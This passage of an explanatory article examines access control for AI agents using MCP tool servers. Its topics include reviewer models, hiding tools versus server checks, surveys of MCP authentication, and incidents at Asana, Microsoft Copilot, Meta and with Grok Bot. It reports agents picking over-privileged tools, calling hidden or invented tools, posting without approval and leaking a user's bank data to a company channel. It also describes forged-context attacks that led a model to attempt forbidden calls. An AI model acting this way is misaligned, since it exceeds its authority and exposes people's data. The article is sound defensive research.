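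Google Cloud sells a reviewer of this kind as "semantic governance". When an agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway holds it and sends it to a second language model, along with the user's request, the conversation, the list of tools and the firm's rules in plain English. The reviewer checks whether the call matches the user's request and obeys the rules. If either check fails, the gateway removes the call and gives the agent a reason. The design comes from Tsai and Bagdasarian's research, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

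Dana's firm could write this rule for `send_email`: "Do not give one customer's account details to another customer unless the first has agreed." Oskar asked the firm to email his balance to Olga, and the reviewer could allow that email if his message was in the conversation. The reviewer could still misread the message or accept a forged one.

PrivacyFlow, the system that Staab and colleagues built, reviews a whole plan before the agent carries it out. It works as follows.

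1. The planner rates the sensitivity of the data and looks for information that would cross from one context to another, such as from family to work.
2. It lists each piece of information the plan would use, with its origin, its subject and what each recipient already knows.
3. Another model call works out what each recipient could infer from the new information.
4. A checker compares every flow with the norms of the context the data came from.
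5. A judge approves the plan, blocks it, sends it back for revision or asks the user. A revision should first try to omit a detail, then make it less precise, then mask it.

The third step addresses a problem that data labels don't solve, because a label doesn't record what the recipient already knows. For example, a hospital that is owed money could match the words "medical hardship" with its own clinical records, even though the phrase may seem vague enough to share.

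Staab and colleagues tested six models on 5,873 office and personal tasks, arranged in 986 sequences. PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with a privacy failure by 53% to 80%, whereas a privacy instruction alone made little difference. The share of whole sequences without a detected failure rose from 51.6% to 81.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 52.9% to 75.1% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's average score for completing tasks fell slightly, from 0.970 to 0.942, while other models lost more usefulness.

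In half of a sample of 200 remaining failures, the planner chose more revealing content than the task required, such as a full street address when the recipient only needed to confirm a postal code. In another 31%, it misjudged how sensitive the information was or whether the recipient had permission. Asking can resolve some doubtful cases, but GPT-5.4 asked the user in 89.4% of tasks, which leaves most of the decisions to the user.

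### Choices inside limits set by code

Critics object that a model is not a security boundary. Google (2025) itself acknowledges that an agent's behaviour isn't always repeatable, even with the same input. Leaks also remain common. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra disclosed protected information in 45% of tasks in one setup, and *CI-Work* (2026) found that nine models broke enterprise privacy norms in 16% to 51% of cases.

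Most defenders of the method reply that they meant it only for choices inside limits that code already enforces. In Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, an agent can't connect to any tool unless an explicit identity policy grants access, and the plain-language rules apply on top of that. Srivastav and colleagues likewise rely on other parts of the system to authenticate the user and stop an attacker from changing the user's role. Klisura and colleagues recommend combining a model's understanding of permissions with structured enforcement.

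The reply is convincing when the reviewer can only take permissions away. A call then runs only if the code permits it and the reviewer approves, so a wrong approval can't let the agent do anything the code forbids. If Dana's assistant runs under her identity, a mistake could reveal Oskar's hospital stay where it doesn't belong, but it couldn't expose the other 9,600 customers. PrivacyFlow needs such limits around it because no code enforces its list of approved information, and the model that carries out the plan can depart from that list.

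The reply doesn't work as well for Bob's summary or the intern's answer. There the model reads facts that the user has no right to receive, so the limits in code must be wider than the user's permissions. If the model makes a mistake, no row policy stops Bob from receiving the confidential figures. A firm could reduce the risk by limiting the model to yes-or-no answers, as Fides can, but Bob would then lose the tailored summary that was the reason for using a model's judgment.

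## Does hiding a tool prevent its use?

Some applications show the model all twelve tool definitions and rely on a check at call time to refuse calls to the forbidden ones. As in Bob's summary, the model then reads more than its user is allowed to have. Practitioners disagree about whether hiding the forbidden tools adds any security.

According to Aptible's *Tool-level access control*, a guide to the company's MCP gateway, hiding tools in the client is only a convenience, and only a check at the gateway can guarantee that restricted tools aren't used. tianpan.co's *Your Planner Knows About Tools Your User Can't Call*, a blog post, also recommends checking every call, but it describes the list of tools shown to each user as "a security boundary" in its own right. The model plans around the tools it sees, and it can describe them to a user who isn't allowed to use them.

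Much of the disagreement disappears once attempts are separated from executions. A forbidden tool runs only if the model calls it and the server accepts the call:

P(tool runs) = P(model calls it) × P(server accepts the call)

Hiding a tool makes the model less likely to try to call it, while a call-time check makes an attempted call less likely to run. If the check is correct, the tool never runs, however often the model tries. With hiding alone, whether the tool runs depends on how the model behaves.

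When forbidden tools are visible, models often call them. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested three models in adversarial scenarios, and they chose unauthorized tools 48% to 68% of the time despite explicit instructions not to. Naming the permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rate to 4% to 37%, depending on the model. Uppala then removed the forbidden tools from the list and reported a rate of 0% "by design", because the model never sees them. This assumes that models never call a tool they haven't been shown, but sometimes they do. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, found models calling incorrect tool names they had invented or misremembered.

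A check outside the model doesn't depend on whether the model attempts a forbidden call. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a forged record in the context led GPT-5.1 to attempt a forbidden call in every trial, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it. Software outside the model required a valid token for such calls, so none could run for either model.

### When the list and the permission differ

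A server can gain a tool while an assistant is using an older list. Suppose Dana's assistant fetches its list at 9:00 and the firm adds `close_account` at 10:00. If the model guesses that name, the server may run the call, because an MCP request includes the tool's name and arguments but not which list the assistant received. tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* points out that tool names are conventional enough for such guesses to succeed. For instance, a project tracker very likely has a tool named `create_issue`.

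The post suggests that the client refuse calls to any tool missing from its copy of the tool list. This is easy to build, but it checks only calls that go through that client. Alternatively, each call could include the version of the list the assistant was using, so the server could reject calls based on an old version. MCP doesn't currently require this.

Kindo's *MCP API scoping* describes a server that checks the organization's current settings on every call, in case an old list still contains a withdrawn tool. But a check can also rely on outdated permissions. Aptible stores each caller's permitted tools for 120 seconds to avoid repeated database queries. If Dana's supervisor lost the right to issue refunds just after the gateway stored the supervisor's permissions, the supervisor's assistant could keep issuing them for almost two minutes.

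Filtering in the client fails more simply, because it has no effect on the server. If Dana's desktop assistant removes `issue_refund` from the list it received, another program using her credentials can still call the tool, and so can a modified copy of the assistant.

Some systems hide tools only to keep the list short and deliberately leave them callable. The Rust module documented in *tool_visibility* on docs.rs always shows the model a general-purpose tool, `ctx_call`, which can run tools that the list omits. MuleSoft offers a similar tool, `invoke_tool`, but its gateway rewrites each call to it as a call to the real tool before applying the access rules. Without this rewriting, a rule that allowed `invoke_tool` would in effect allow every tool it can run.

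Finally, the list and the check may follow different rules. If the firm hides `issue_refund` while the supervisor's assistant drafts an email, a check based only on the supervisor's permissions would still allow a refund. To enforce a restriction based on the task, the check must take both the task and the user as inputs.

### Separate settings in Myko

Myko, server software that offers an application's queries, reports and commands as MCP tools, has separate rules for visibility, based on tool names, and callability, based on the values of a tool's arguments. For Dana, the firm could hide `issue_refund` and let her assistant call `read_template` only for the "reminder" and "receipt" templates.

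When a call arrives, Myko handles it as follows.

1. It compares the tool's name with the visibility rules. If the tool is hidden, the server returns "Unknown tool", exactly as it would for a tool that doesn't exist.
2. It compares the arguments with the callability rules. If a value isn't allowed, the server returns a tool error that names the argument.
3. If both checks pass, it runs the tool.

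In Myko, a hidden tool also can't be called, so a call to `issue_refund` fails even if the model guesses the name. The server publishes the format of each tool's arguments in a second list, and the same visibility rules keep hidden tools out of it. A separate setting controls whether a tool can be called, which is useful when a tool should be visible to the model but usable only in certain ways.

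The rules themselves are less secure. They arrive in the headers of each web request, or in environment variables when the server runs locally, so they protect the firm only if its own gateway sets them and the user can't change them. If there are no rules, every tool is visible and callable. If the callability rules contain a formatting error, Myko logs a warning and ignores them, because its developers thought blocking requests over a bad setting would be worse. Name patterns may have a star at the beginning or the end but not both, so a rule meant to hide `*refund*` would hide nothing. These defaults suit a convenience feature, but a server used for access control should refuse calls when it can't read its rules.

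### What tool descriptions reveal

A call-time check can't stop the model from talking about a forbidden tool, because the check runs only when a tool is called. In an example from tianpan.co, a customer on a free plan asks a support assistant to refund an order. The assistant correctly refuses, saying that only managers can issue refunds, but the customer now knows that the system has a refund function and which role controls it.

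An assistant can reveal details in the same way by asking a helpful question. If it asks whether to make a deletion permanent or reversible, the user learns that both options exist. Some developers also put account numbers or the internal names of unreleased features in tool descriptions, and the model may repeat them.

How much it matters if a user learns about a hidden tool depends on who the user is. An employee who learns that her supervisor can issue refunds knows whom to ask, but an outsider could use the same information to decide which employee to impersonate. A firm can hide the refund tool from the employee's assistant and still tell the assistant, in one sentence of the prompt, to refer refund requests to a supervisor.

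Hiding a tool makes its disclosure less likely but doesn't rule it out. A tianpan.co post recommends logging in as the least privileged user, asking direct and indirect questions about the system's abilities, and searching the answers for hidden tool names. The post says most agents fail 15% to 40% of such questions the first time, but it gives no data for that figure.

### Labelling powerful tools instead of hiding them

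A firm can't hide all its powerful tools, because some users need them. The model then has to choose among the permitted tools, and their descriptions also affect its choice.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench for the 544-scenario study mentioned earlier, *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario has a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three are standard tools, and three have more power than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. The standard tools go through the normal personnel process, with its checks and logs, while one of the more powerful tools writes directly to the employee database. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that the standard tools were sufficient.

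The benchmark also makes standard tools fail temporarily, for reasons unrelated to permissions. It counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones. The rate of over-privileged choices was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, but 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Failures had a large effect on these choices. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two.

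Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of over-privileged tools. One such method lowered the over-privileged rate from 68.8% to 62.5% for a Ministral model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% for a Qwen model. Training specifically to choose less powerful tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, adding a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" for a standard tool or "administer, cost 8/10" for a powerful one. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions: no addition, the labels, an instruction to follow least privilege, both together, and control labels that gave only a typical response time. The first call to each standard tool failed and a second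 call succeeded, while the powerful tools always worked.

The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

| Condition | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at all | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
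| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

Privilege labels cut premature use by half, or 19.3 percentage points. Response-time labels didn't reduce it on any of the eight models, so the benefit came from the information about privilege, not the extra text. On DeepSeek-v3.2, response-time labels raised premature use by 12.1 points, which shows that irrelevant details in a tool's description can change what a model does.

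However, the labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one standard tool, received an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools once before switching to the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, and the call succeeded. The instruction advised the agent to retry or to look for other tools at the same level, so some of the improvement may come from that advice rather than from a better understanding of privilege.

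The rise from 18.8% to 51.1% was the largest for any model, but other models reached higher rates. GPT-5.2 completed 68.9% of scenarios without a powerful tool when it had only the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools under any condition. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The researchers counted this as not completing the task, though it may be the safer response.

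The experiment is good evidence that models choose differently among permitted tools when they can see how powerful each one is. It provides little evidence about access control, because the software allowed every call. Even with both additions, Qwen3.5-397B used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. A model may also follow a wrong label, because in a smaller test on two Qwen models, most of the effect remained when 30% of the label values were random. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend labels as a lightweight addition to enforcement, but they didn't test the two together.

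### How often models call unlisted tools

One of the eight models in that study, Llama-3.1-8B, often called tools that weren't in the scenario. It did so in 96 of the 544 scenarios with no labels added, 173 with response-time labels and 296 with privilege labels. These counts directly measure calls to unlisted tools, but only for one small, older model. They also don't show how many such calls would have run, because there were no hidden tools for the invented names to match.

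Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide figures for newer models in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They gave each model about 1,000 requests with a list containing one correct tool, then repeated the test after renaming that tool but keeping its description. For example, `book_flight` became `trip_reservation`. The table shows how often the model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool.

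| Model | Original name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% |

These rates include calls to the wrong listed tool, so they are upper limits on how often the models called an unlisted tool in this test. The researchers turned off extended reasoning, which may have affected the results.

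Renaming causes trouble because models evidently have habitual names for common tools, and some keep using them when the list contains different names. Qi and colleagues removed the list and asked six open models to choose a tool ten times for each request. On average, a model's most common choice made up 61% to 78% of its answers.

Dana's firm is at risk if a hidden tool has a name that models use out of habit, and `issue_refund` may well be one. The firm could give the tool an obscure name that a model is unlikely to guess. But the supervisor's assistant needs to find that tool on its own list, and the renaming results suggest that it would make more mistakes with an obscure name.

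### An experiment that would settle it

The available studies measure parts of the problem. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) compares six ways of choosing which tools to show, and records the visible tools, the model's choice and whether the call ran. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) also tests which tools to show, but it deliberately leaves out permissions. Iyer and Babu's tests hid forbidden tools and refused calls to them at the same time. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks under four conditions:

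| Condition | Forbidden tool on the list? | Server refuses the call? | Main result to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | No | How often the tool runs without protection |
| Hiding alone | No | No | How often a hidden tool still runs |
| Check alone | Yes | Yes | Refused calls, disclosures and unfinished tasks |
| Both | No | Yes | Whether hiding improves on the check alone |

In the hiding-only condition, the hidden tool must still work, or a correct guess would look like a harmless error. The researchers should count attempts and executions separately and search the agents' answers for hidden names. They would also need a fifth condition that removes the same number of harmless tools from the list. Like the response-time labels, this condition would show whether an improvement came from hiding the forbidden tool or just from changing the text the model reads.

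Some tasks should be ones the permitted tools can't complete, because that is when a model is most likely to invent a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses such tasks, for instance a question about the weather when the only available tool is a calculator. In other tasks, a document should mention the hidden tool or the user should ask for it by name.

If hidden tools run even occasionally, hiding can't serve as the only access control. A result of zero would be less conclusive, because even if no hidden tool ran in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). At 10,000 similar requests a day, that would allow up to 100 forbidden calls. For a firm that already checks every call, the comparison between the last two conditions matters more, because it would show whether a filtered list reduces disclosures and wasted calls enough to justify maintaining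 it.

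## Are the user's own permissions a sufficient limit?

A server that blocks every forbidden tool still has to let Dana's assistant call `read_invoice`. A common view is that the tool should return whatever Dana could open herself. A firm can enforce that limit by running each query under her identity and filtering rows in the database. That leaves the questions of whether deployed assistants keep to the limit and whether it would be strict enough if they did.

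### Measurements of deployed servers

The large surveys so far measure whether and how MCP servers make callers identify themselves, which is easier to measure than record limits. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent an opening MCP message to 28,715 candidates and kept the 7,973 that answered as MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on a static key, a fixed secret that the client sends with its requests.

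The researchers then examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold sensitive data, but one was connected to a firm's customer management system. The firm had intended it for internal use, but anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of the sample, so we can't tell from this case how common such exposure is.

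*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a static key, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines open servers with those that used static keys. Padilla's sample also left out servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, which removed many of the better-protected ones. In one of Padilla's four scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools with no credential, well below the 40.55% in the larger study.

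These are also snapshots of a population that changes quickly, as 41.6% of the 464 servers in that scan had disappeared three days later. A credential doesn't always protect much, because some of the static tokens Padilla found were empty or easy to predict.

OAuth has its own weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. But they could test only servers that let new client programs register automatically, and they had to leave out 316 because of strict enterprise access controls. The result is therefore weak evidence about the most carefully guarded servers.

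### One caller's login used for another

A server can check a login properly and then apply it to the wrong person. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. It could happen in Dana's firm as follows.

1. At 9:00, Dana's supervisor logs in to the billing service through the firm's tool server.
2. The server stores the credential so that the supervisor won't have to log in again.
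3. At 11:00, Dana's assistant calls `read_invoice`. The server doesn't check who is calling and uses the stored credential.
4. The billing service identifies the caller as the supervisor and returns any invoice the supervisor may read.

The row policy works as the firm wrote it, but it applies to the supervisor instead of Dana, even though nobody has stolen a credential.

Huang and colleagues analyzed the source code of 6,137 MCP server projects and judged 2,846 of them, or 46.4%, insecure. That figure combines three faults:

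| Fault | Projects |
|---|---|
| Some tools have no authorization check | 1,279 |
| The server checks once and reuses the result for later calls | 242 |
| The server checks while running, but only partly or by relying on what it holds in memory | 1,639 |

The counts add up to more than 2,846, evidently because one project can have several faults. The second row is the clearest form of caller identity confusion and covers about 4% of all the projects. The other two faults can have the same effect if the server holds someone's credentials, so the true share of projects with this problem is probably higher than 4%, but the 46.4% figure does not measure it.

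Popular projects were no safer. Only 34.8% of those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars passed the analysis, compared with 48.1% of those with 50 or fewer, though the popular group contained fewer than a hundred projects.

The three studies disagree partly because they sampled different things:

| Study | Sample | Main result | What the sample misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% required no credential | Servers inside company networks |
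| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% lacked OAuth | Servers that refused the opening message |
| Huang and colleagues | Code of 6,137 projects | 46.4% had insecure authorization | Whether and where anyone runs the code |

Some of the projects in the last row run on one person's computer, where a missing check is less serious than on a server that a department shares. Even so, several agents on the same computer can still use one another's access.

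### What a login leaves open

A server that doesn't identify its callers can't apply their individual permissions, so the open servers fail the test. The others may fail it too. A survey would count a tool server among those with OAuth even if it queried the database through a service account, which ignores each worker's own limits. A direct test would be to log in as two users with different rights, make the same call as each, and compare the records returned. The figures above don't come from such tests.

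*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that some firms give every employee the same token or key for a server, typically with all-or-nothing access. Finance staff should see revenue forecasts and engineers should not, but the server receives the same token from both. The logs record every action under one identity, so the firm can't determine who read a forecast. If the token leaks from one employee's computer, the firm has to replace it on everyone's.

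A general-purpose tool increases the damage a shared token can cause. The database company Snowflake offers an official MCP server with a tool named `execute_sql`, which accepts any query the model writes. Combined with a shared token, it gives each employee's assistant access to every table the token can reach. Errico and colleagues recommend narrow tools such as `get_revenue_for_month`, which run queries that the firm's data team has reviewed. The identity the query runs under matters at least as much, since a row policy can limit even a query the model writes itself. All three authors work for technology vendors, and they don't estimate how common shared tokens are.

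### Asana's exposure of other customers' data

The project-management company Asana had a confirmed failure at the record layer. It released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and took it offline on 4 June after discovering a bug. According to Asana's notice to customers, quoted in UpGuard (2025), the bug could have exposed their information "to other Asana MCP users". Asana found no sign that anyone had viewed another organization's data, and said the incident did not involve an attack.

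According to SANS's *NewsBites*, the exposure let users reach data in other customers' accounts, but only the types of data that their own permissions allowed. Someone who was allowed to read tasks might therefore have received another company's tasks. The software restricted which operations a user could perform but failed to restrict whose records those operations covered. A call-time check would have approved such a request because the user had permission to read tasks.

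Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025). The server was running again on 17 June, according to IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which copies Asana's status notices. Asana's developer guide says that its current server uses OAuth and issues tokens that work only there. This limits what a thief could do with a stolen token, but the server's code must still keep each customer's records separate.

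### Permissions wider than anyone intended

Even if Dana's firm avoids all these faults and her assistant can reach exactly what she can, her permissions may still be wider than anyone intended. Suppose that three years ago a personnel manager saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff. Dana has never come across it because she didn't know where to look. When she asks the assistant what the firm has said about pay for weekend shifts, the search ranks the spreadsheet highly, and the answer includes a colleague's salary.

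The assistant used Dana's identity, so a permission filter would approve the spreadsheet whether it ran before or after the search. The manager made the mistake long before the firm had an assistant. A careless permission could go years without doing much harm when finding a file took effort and luck, but an assistant that searches everything removes that protection.

Users can also create broad access themselves. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two systems for tracking work, email and customer support. Each connection is useful, and the manager may not notice how much the agent can reach once it has all five. Granting access is often easy. Heaton (2026) writes in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that Microsoft 365 by default lets employees give an outside app access to their mailbox by clicking "Allow",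 without asking an administrator.

The proper fix for the spreadsheet is to correct the folder's permissions, but the firm has to find the folder first. Until then, it can restrict the assistant more than the user. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, a firm can label emails and files as confidential and write a policy that keeps Copilot from processing them, even for users who are allowed to open them.

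### Copilot and the confidential emails

That stricter limit failed in early 2026, when a code error let Copilot Chat use emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Customers reported the fault on 21 January and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders didn't appear to be affected.

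Microsoft said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". The users had written the emails themselves. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* accepts this but calls it beside the point, because the policies concerned what the AI was allowed to process.

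The mailbox permissions worked, but the control over which of a user's own emails could enter the model's context failed. This would hardly count as a security failure if the user's permissions were a sufficient limit. The firms that wrote the policies for that control had decided that permissions were not enough, and they had some reason to. Users know that a confidential email is in their Drafts folder, but they may not notice that a summary draws on it before they forward the summary to someone else.

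### Records that are harmless alone

Permissions usually apply to one record at a time, so they can miss what several records reveal together. Suppose all staff may see the total annual pay of each team, month by month, along with a list of who works in it. The support team's total was $210,000 in March and $168,000 in April, and only Eva left in between:

$210,000 − $168,000 = $42,000

If nobody else's pay changed, Eva earned $42,000 a year. Neither total names her, and Dana is allowed to read both. Dana could have done the subtraction herself, but she would have needed a reason to compare the totals. If she asks an assistant why the team's costs fell in April, it might include Eva's salary in a helpful answer.

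Row policies don't prevent this, since Dana may read each record. Labels that list permitted readers don't prevent it either, because Dana is listed on both totals and therefore on anything the model works out from them. The firm could stop publishing totals for small teams, or have a second model review what an answer lets its reader infer, as PrivacyFlow does. Such disclosures are hard to count because the access log would show only permitted reads.

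### Delivery to the wrong place

A user's permissions also don't determine who else should receive the information. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, discovered this with a personal finance agent in autumn 2026, according to Heaton's summary of Mac's account to Business Insider. Mac gave the agent read-only access to his personal bank accounts and asked for a monthly report. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat with his agents that he had named "My Personal Exec Team".

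On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to a channel called "Exec-team" in the Slack of Mac's company. His head of product wrote to him, assuming he had meant to share the company's bank balance, but the report showed Mac's own balance, savings and largest expenses of the month.

The finance agent could post there because Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and they all shared connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, identifies the product as Grok Bot and reports that the agents shared one cloud computer. Mac later disconnected his bank, payments, calendars and Google account.

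Nobody attacked the agent, and it never exceeded Mac's authority, because he was entitled to read his accounts and post in his company's Slack. Read-only access kept the agent from moving his money but didn't limit who could learn his balances. Limiting which records the agent could reach would not have helped, because it needed those balances for the report.

Restrictions at two other layers were missing. At the tool layer, the finance agent had a connection to the company's Slack that its task didn't require. At the context layer, no code enforced the instruction that only Mac should receive the report. Without the Slack connection, the agent could not have made the post. A label naming Mac as the only permitted reader would also have blocked the post, because other people could read the channel.

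An incident at Meta in March 2026 also began with a message in the wrong place. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to The Information, the agent then posted an answer there without approval. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* quotes a report by The Verge that only the employee who had requested the analysis was supposed to see the answer. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, which briefly exposed sensitive company and user data to staff who were not authorized to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and said "no user data was mishandled".

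The missing restriction here was at the tool layer. A check at call time that required approval for every post would have held the answer until the engineer read it, though they might have approved it anyway. Limiting what the agent could read would have made no difference, because the exposure came from what a person did with its advice.

### Less than the user's full authority

Defenders of this limit can reply that the user's permissions were only meant as a maximum, and that each task should receive less. Mac's finance agent needed only to read his bank accounts and post in one private chat, and Dana's assistant needs only one customer's records to write an email. The principle of least privilege supports this view if it applies to each task rather than to the user's whole job.

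Prompt injection strengthens the argument, because Dana's permissions reflect how far the firm trusts her, but a planted instruction lets someone else use them. Errico and colleagues cite a rule of thumb, known as the "lethal trifecta", that an agent is at risk of leaking data when it can read private information, encounters text from untrusted sources and can send messages out. Dana's job involves all three, since she reads invoices, opens customers' letters and sends email. The firm can't take any of them away from her, but it can withhold one from the assistant for a particular task. For example, an assistant that drafts an email for Dana to send has only the first two.

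The user's permissions alone also don't keep an agent to its task. In the first hotel test by Baig and colleagues, the server allowed every attempt to fetch another hotel's figures, because the user had permission to see them.

For Dana's email to Olga Berg, the firm could choose among several limits:

| Authority for this task | Customers within reach | Mistake still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's service account | 10,000 | A colleague's customer appears in the draft |
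| All of Dana's permissions | 400 | Any of her other customers appears in the draft |
| Customers named Berg | 2 | Olga receives Oskar's balance |
| The customer Dana selects | 1 | The draft includes more about Olga than it needs |

The last limit requires an extra step, in which `search_customers` would return only names and customer numbers and Dana would select Olga. Ordinary code would then allow `read_invoice` only for Olga's number, which would rule out confusion between the two Bergs. The same limit would be useless if Dana asked which of her customers were overdue, because that task needs the invoices of all 400. The firm would have to tell these two kinds of request apart before the assistant started work.

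Few organizations seem to prioritize explicit limits on what an agent may do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other option. About a quarter also said that in the past year an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have. The survey doesn't show whether narrower permissions would have prevented those cases.

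Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that firms don't want to disrupt work it already does well. He said firms plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

### Evidence for a workable limit

A firm could start with its logs. For a sample of real tasks, it could compare the records the user was allowed to read, the records the agent opened and the records it needed for the answer. If Dana's assistant can reach 400 customers' records but typically opens two, the limit could be much tighter. But many firms may not have these logs. In the survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how their AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

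Logs can also overstate the access an agent needs, because an agent with broad access may open more than its task requires. If the assistant exports the whole billing table to find one invoice, the whole table will appear necessary from its log. Logs can understate the access needed when they cover too short a period to include rare tasks. After a month of ordinary emails, a limit of one customer could look sufficient, but Dana has to prepare a report on all her customers at the end of the quarter.

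A trial would give better evidence. Using test data, the firm could randomly assign similar tasks to the last three limits in the table, then count how many tasks the assistant finished and how often it disclosed something to the wrong person. Some tasks should include conditions that caused trouble in practice, such as two customers with similar names, a private chat and a company channel that are easy to confuse, or a letter with a planted instruction. If the assistant finished as many emails with access to one customer as with access to 400, the firm would have no reason to grant the wider access for that kind of task.

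The firm should also record how often the assistant asked for more access and whether Dana read those requests before approving them. A limit of one customer offers little protection if she routinely extends it to 400 without reading the requests.

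## Can a later filter remove what the model has already read?

Limiting the assistant to one customer works for Olga's email, but not for a task that compares the two Bergs. After that comparison, the firm could leave Oskar's details in the assistant's context and rely on a filter to check each message to Olga before it goes out.

This kind of filter can stop many disclosures, but it can't guarantee secrecy. The probability of each word a language model produces depends on its whole context, so Oskar's record can affect the wording of a message that never mentions him. How much this matters depends on the size of the effect and on how many messages someone can collect.

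### What a guarantee would require

This guarantee is called noninterference, and Goguen and Meseguer defined it precisely in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It requires that one group of users see the same outputs as if the other group had never issued a command, as restated in *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, noninterference has provided a formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of classified information.

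The original definition applies to machines that always produce the same output from the same input. A language model's output is partly random, so its probabilities have to match instead. Let s and s′ be two possible values of a secret, with everything else in the context unchanged. For any text z that might come out of the filter, the requirement is:

P(z | s) = P(z | s′)

Here z is everything the recipient sees, including refusals. If the equation holds for all values of the secret, the recipient learns nothing about the secret, however many messages they collect. Any text that is more likely under one value than another is evidence about the secret.

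The equation holds if a filter always releases the same text, or if software discards the model's draft and puts Olga's balance into a standard letter. But an ordinary filter releases most drafts unchanged, so most of the secret's effect on the probabilities of different drafts carries over to the released text.

Researchers can prove noninterference for some of the software around a language model. Zhou and Zhang describe LLMbda, a formal model of agents that track labels. Its machine-checked proofs establish limits on how protected inputs can affect the outputs others see. The proofs cover how labels spread through conversations and generated code, but not a filter that reads only the finished text.

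### How small differences add up

Suppose Olga considers it equally likely that Oskar has or hasn't paid his invoice. She writes to the assistant several times about her own account, and it ends each reply with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes". Oskar's invoice is still in the context and slightly affects the choice. The probabilities below are invented:

| Ending | If Oskar has paid | If he hasn't |
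|---|---|---|
| "Kind regards" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Best wishes" | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A single "Kind regards" is 1.5 times as likely if Oskar has paid, so it raises the probability that he has from 50% to 60%. A "Best wishes" has the opposite effect and cancels it out. Suppose that twelve of twenty independent replies end with "Kind regards":

odds that he has paid = 1.5¹² × (1/1.5)⁸ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5 to 1

Olga could then be about 84% sure that Oskar has paid, although no reply mentioned him. Twelve is the average number to expect if he has paid. With 60 out of 100, the odds that he has paid would be 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1.

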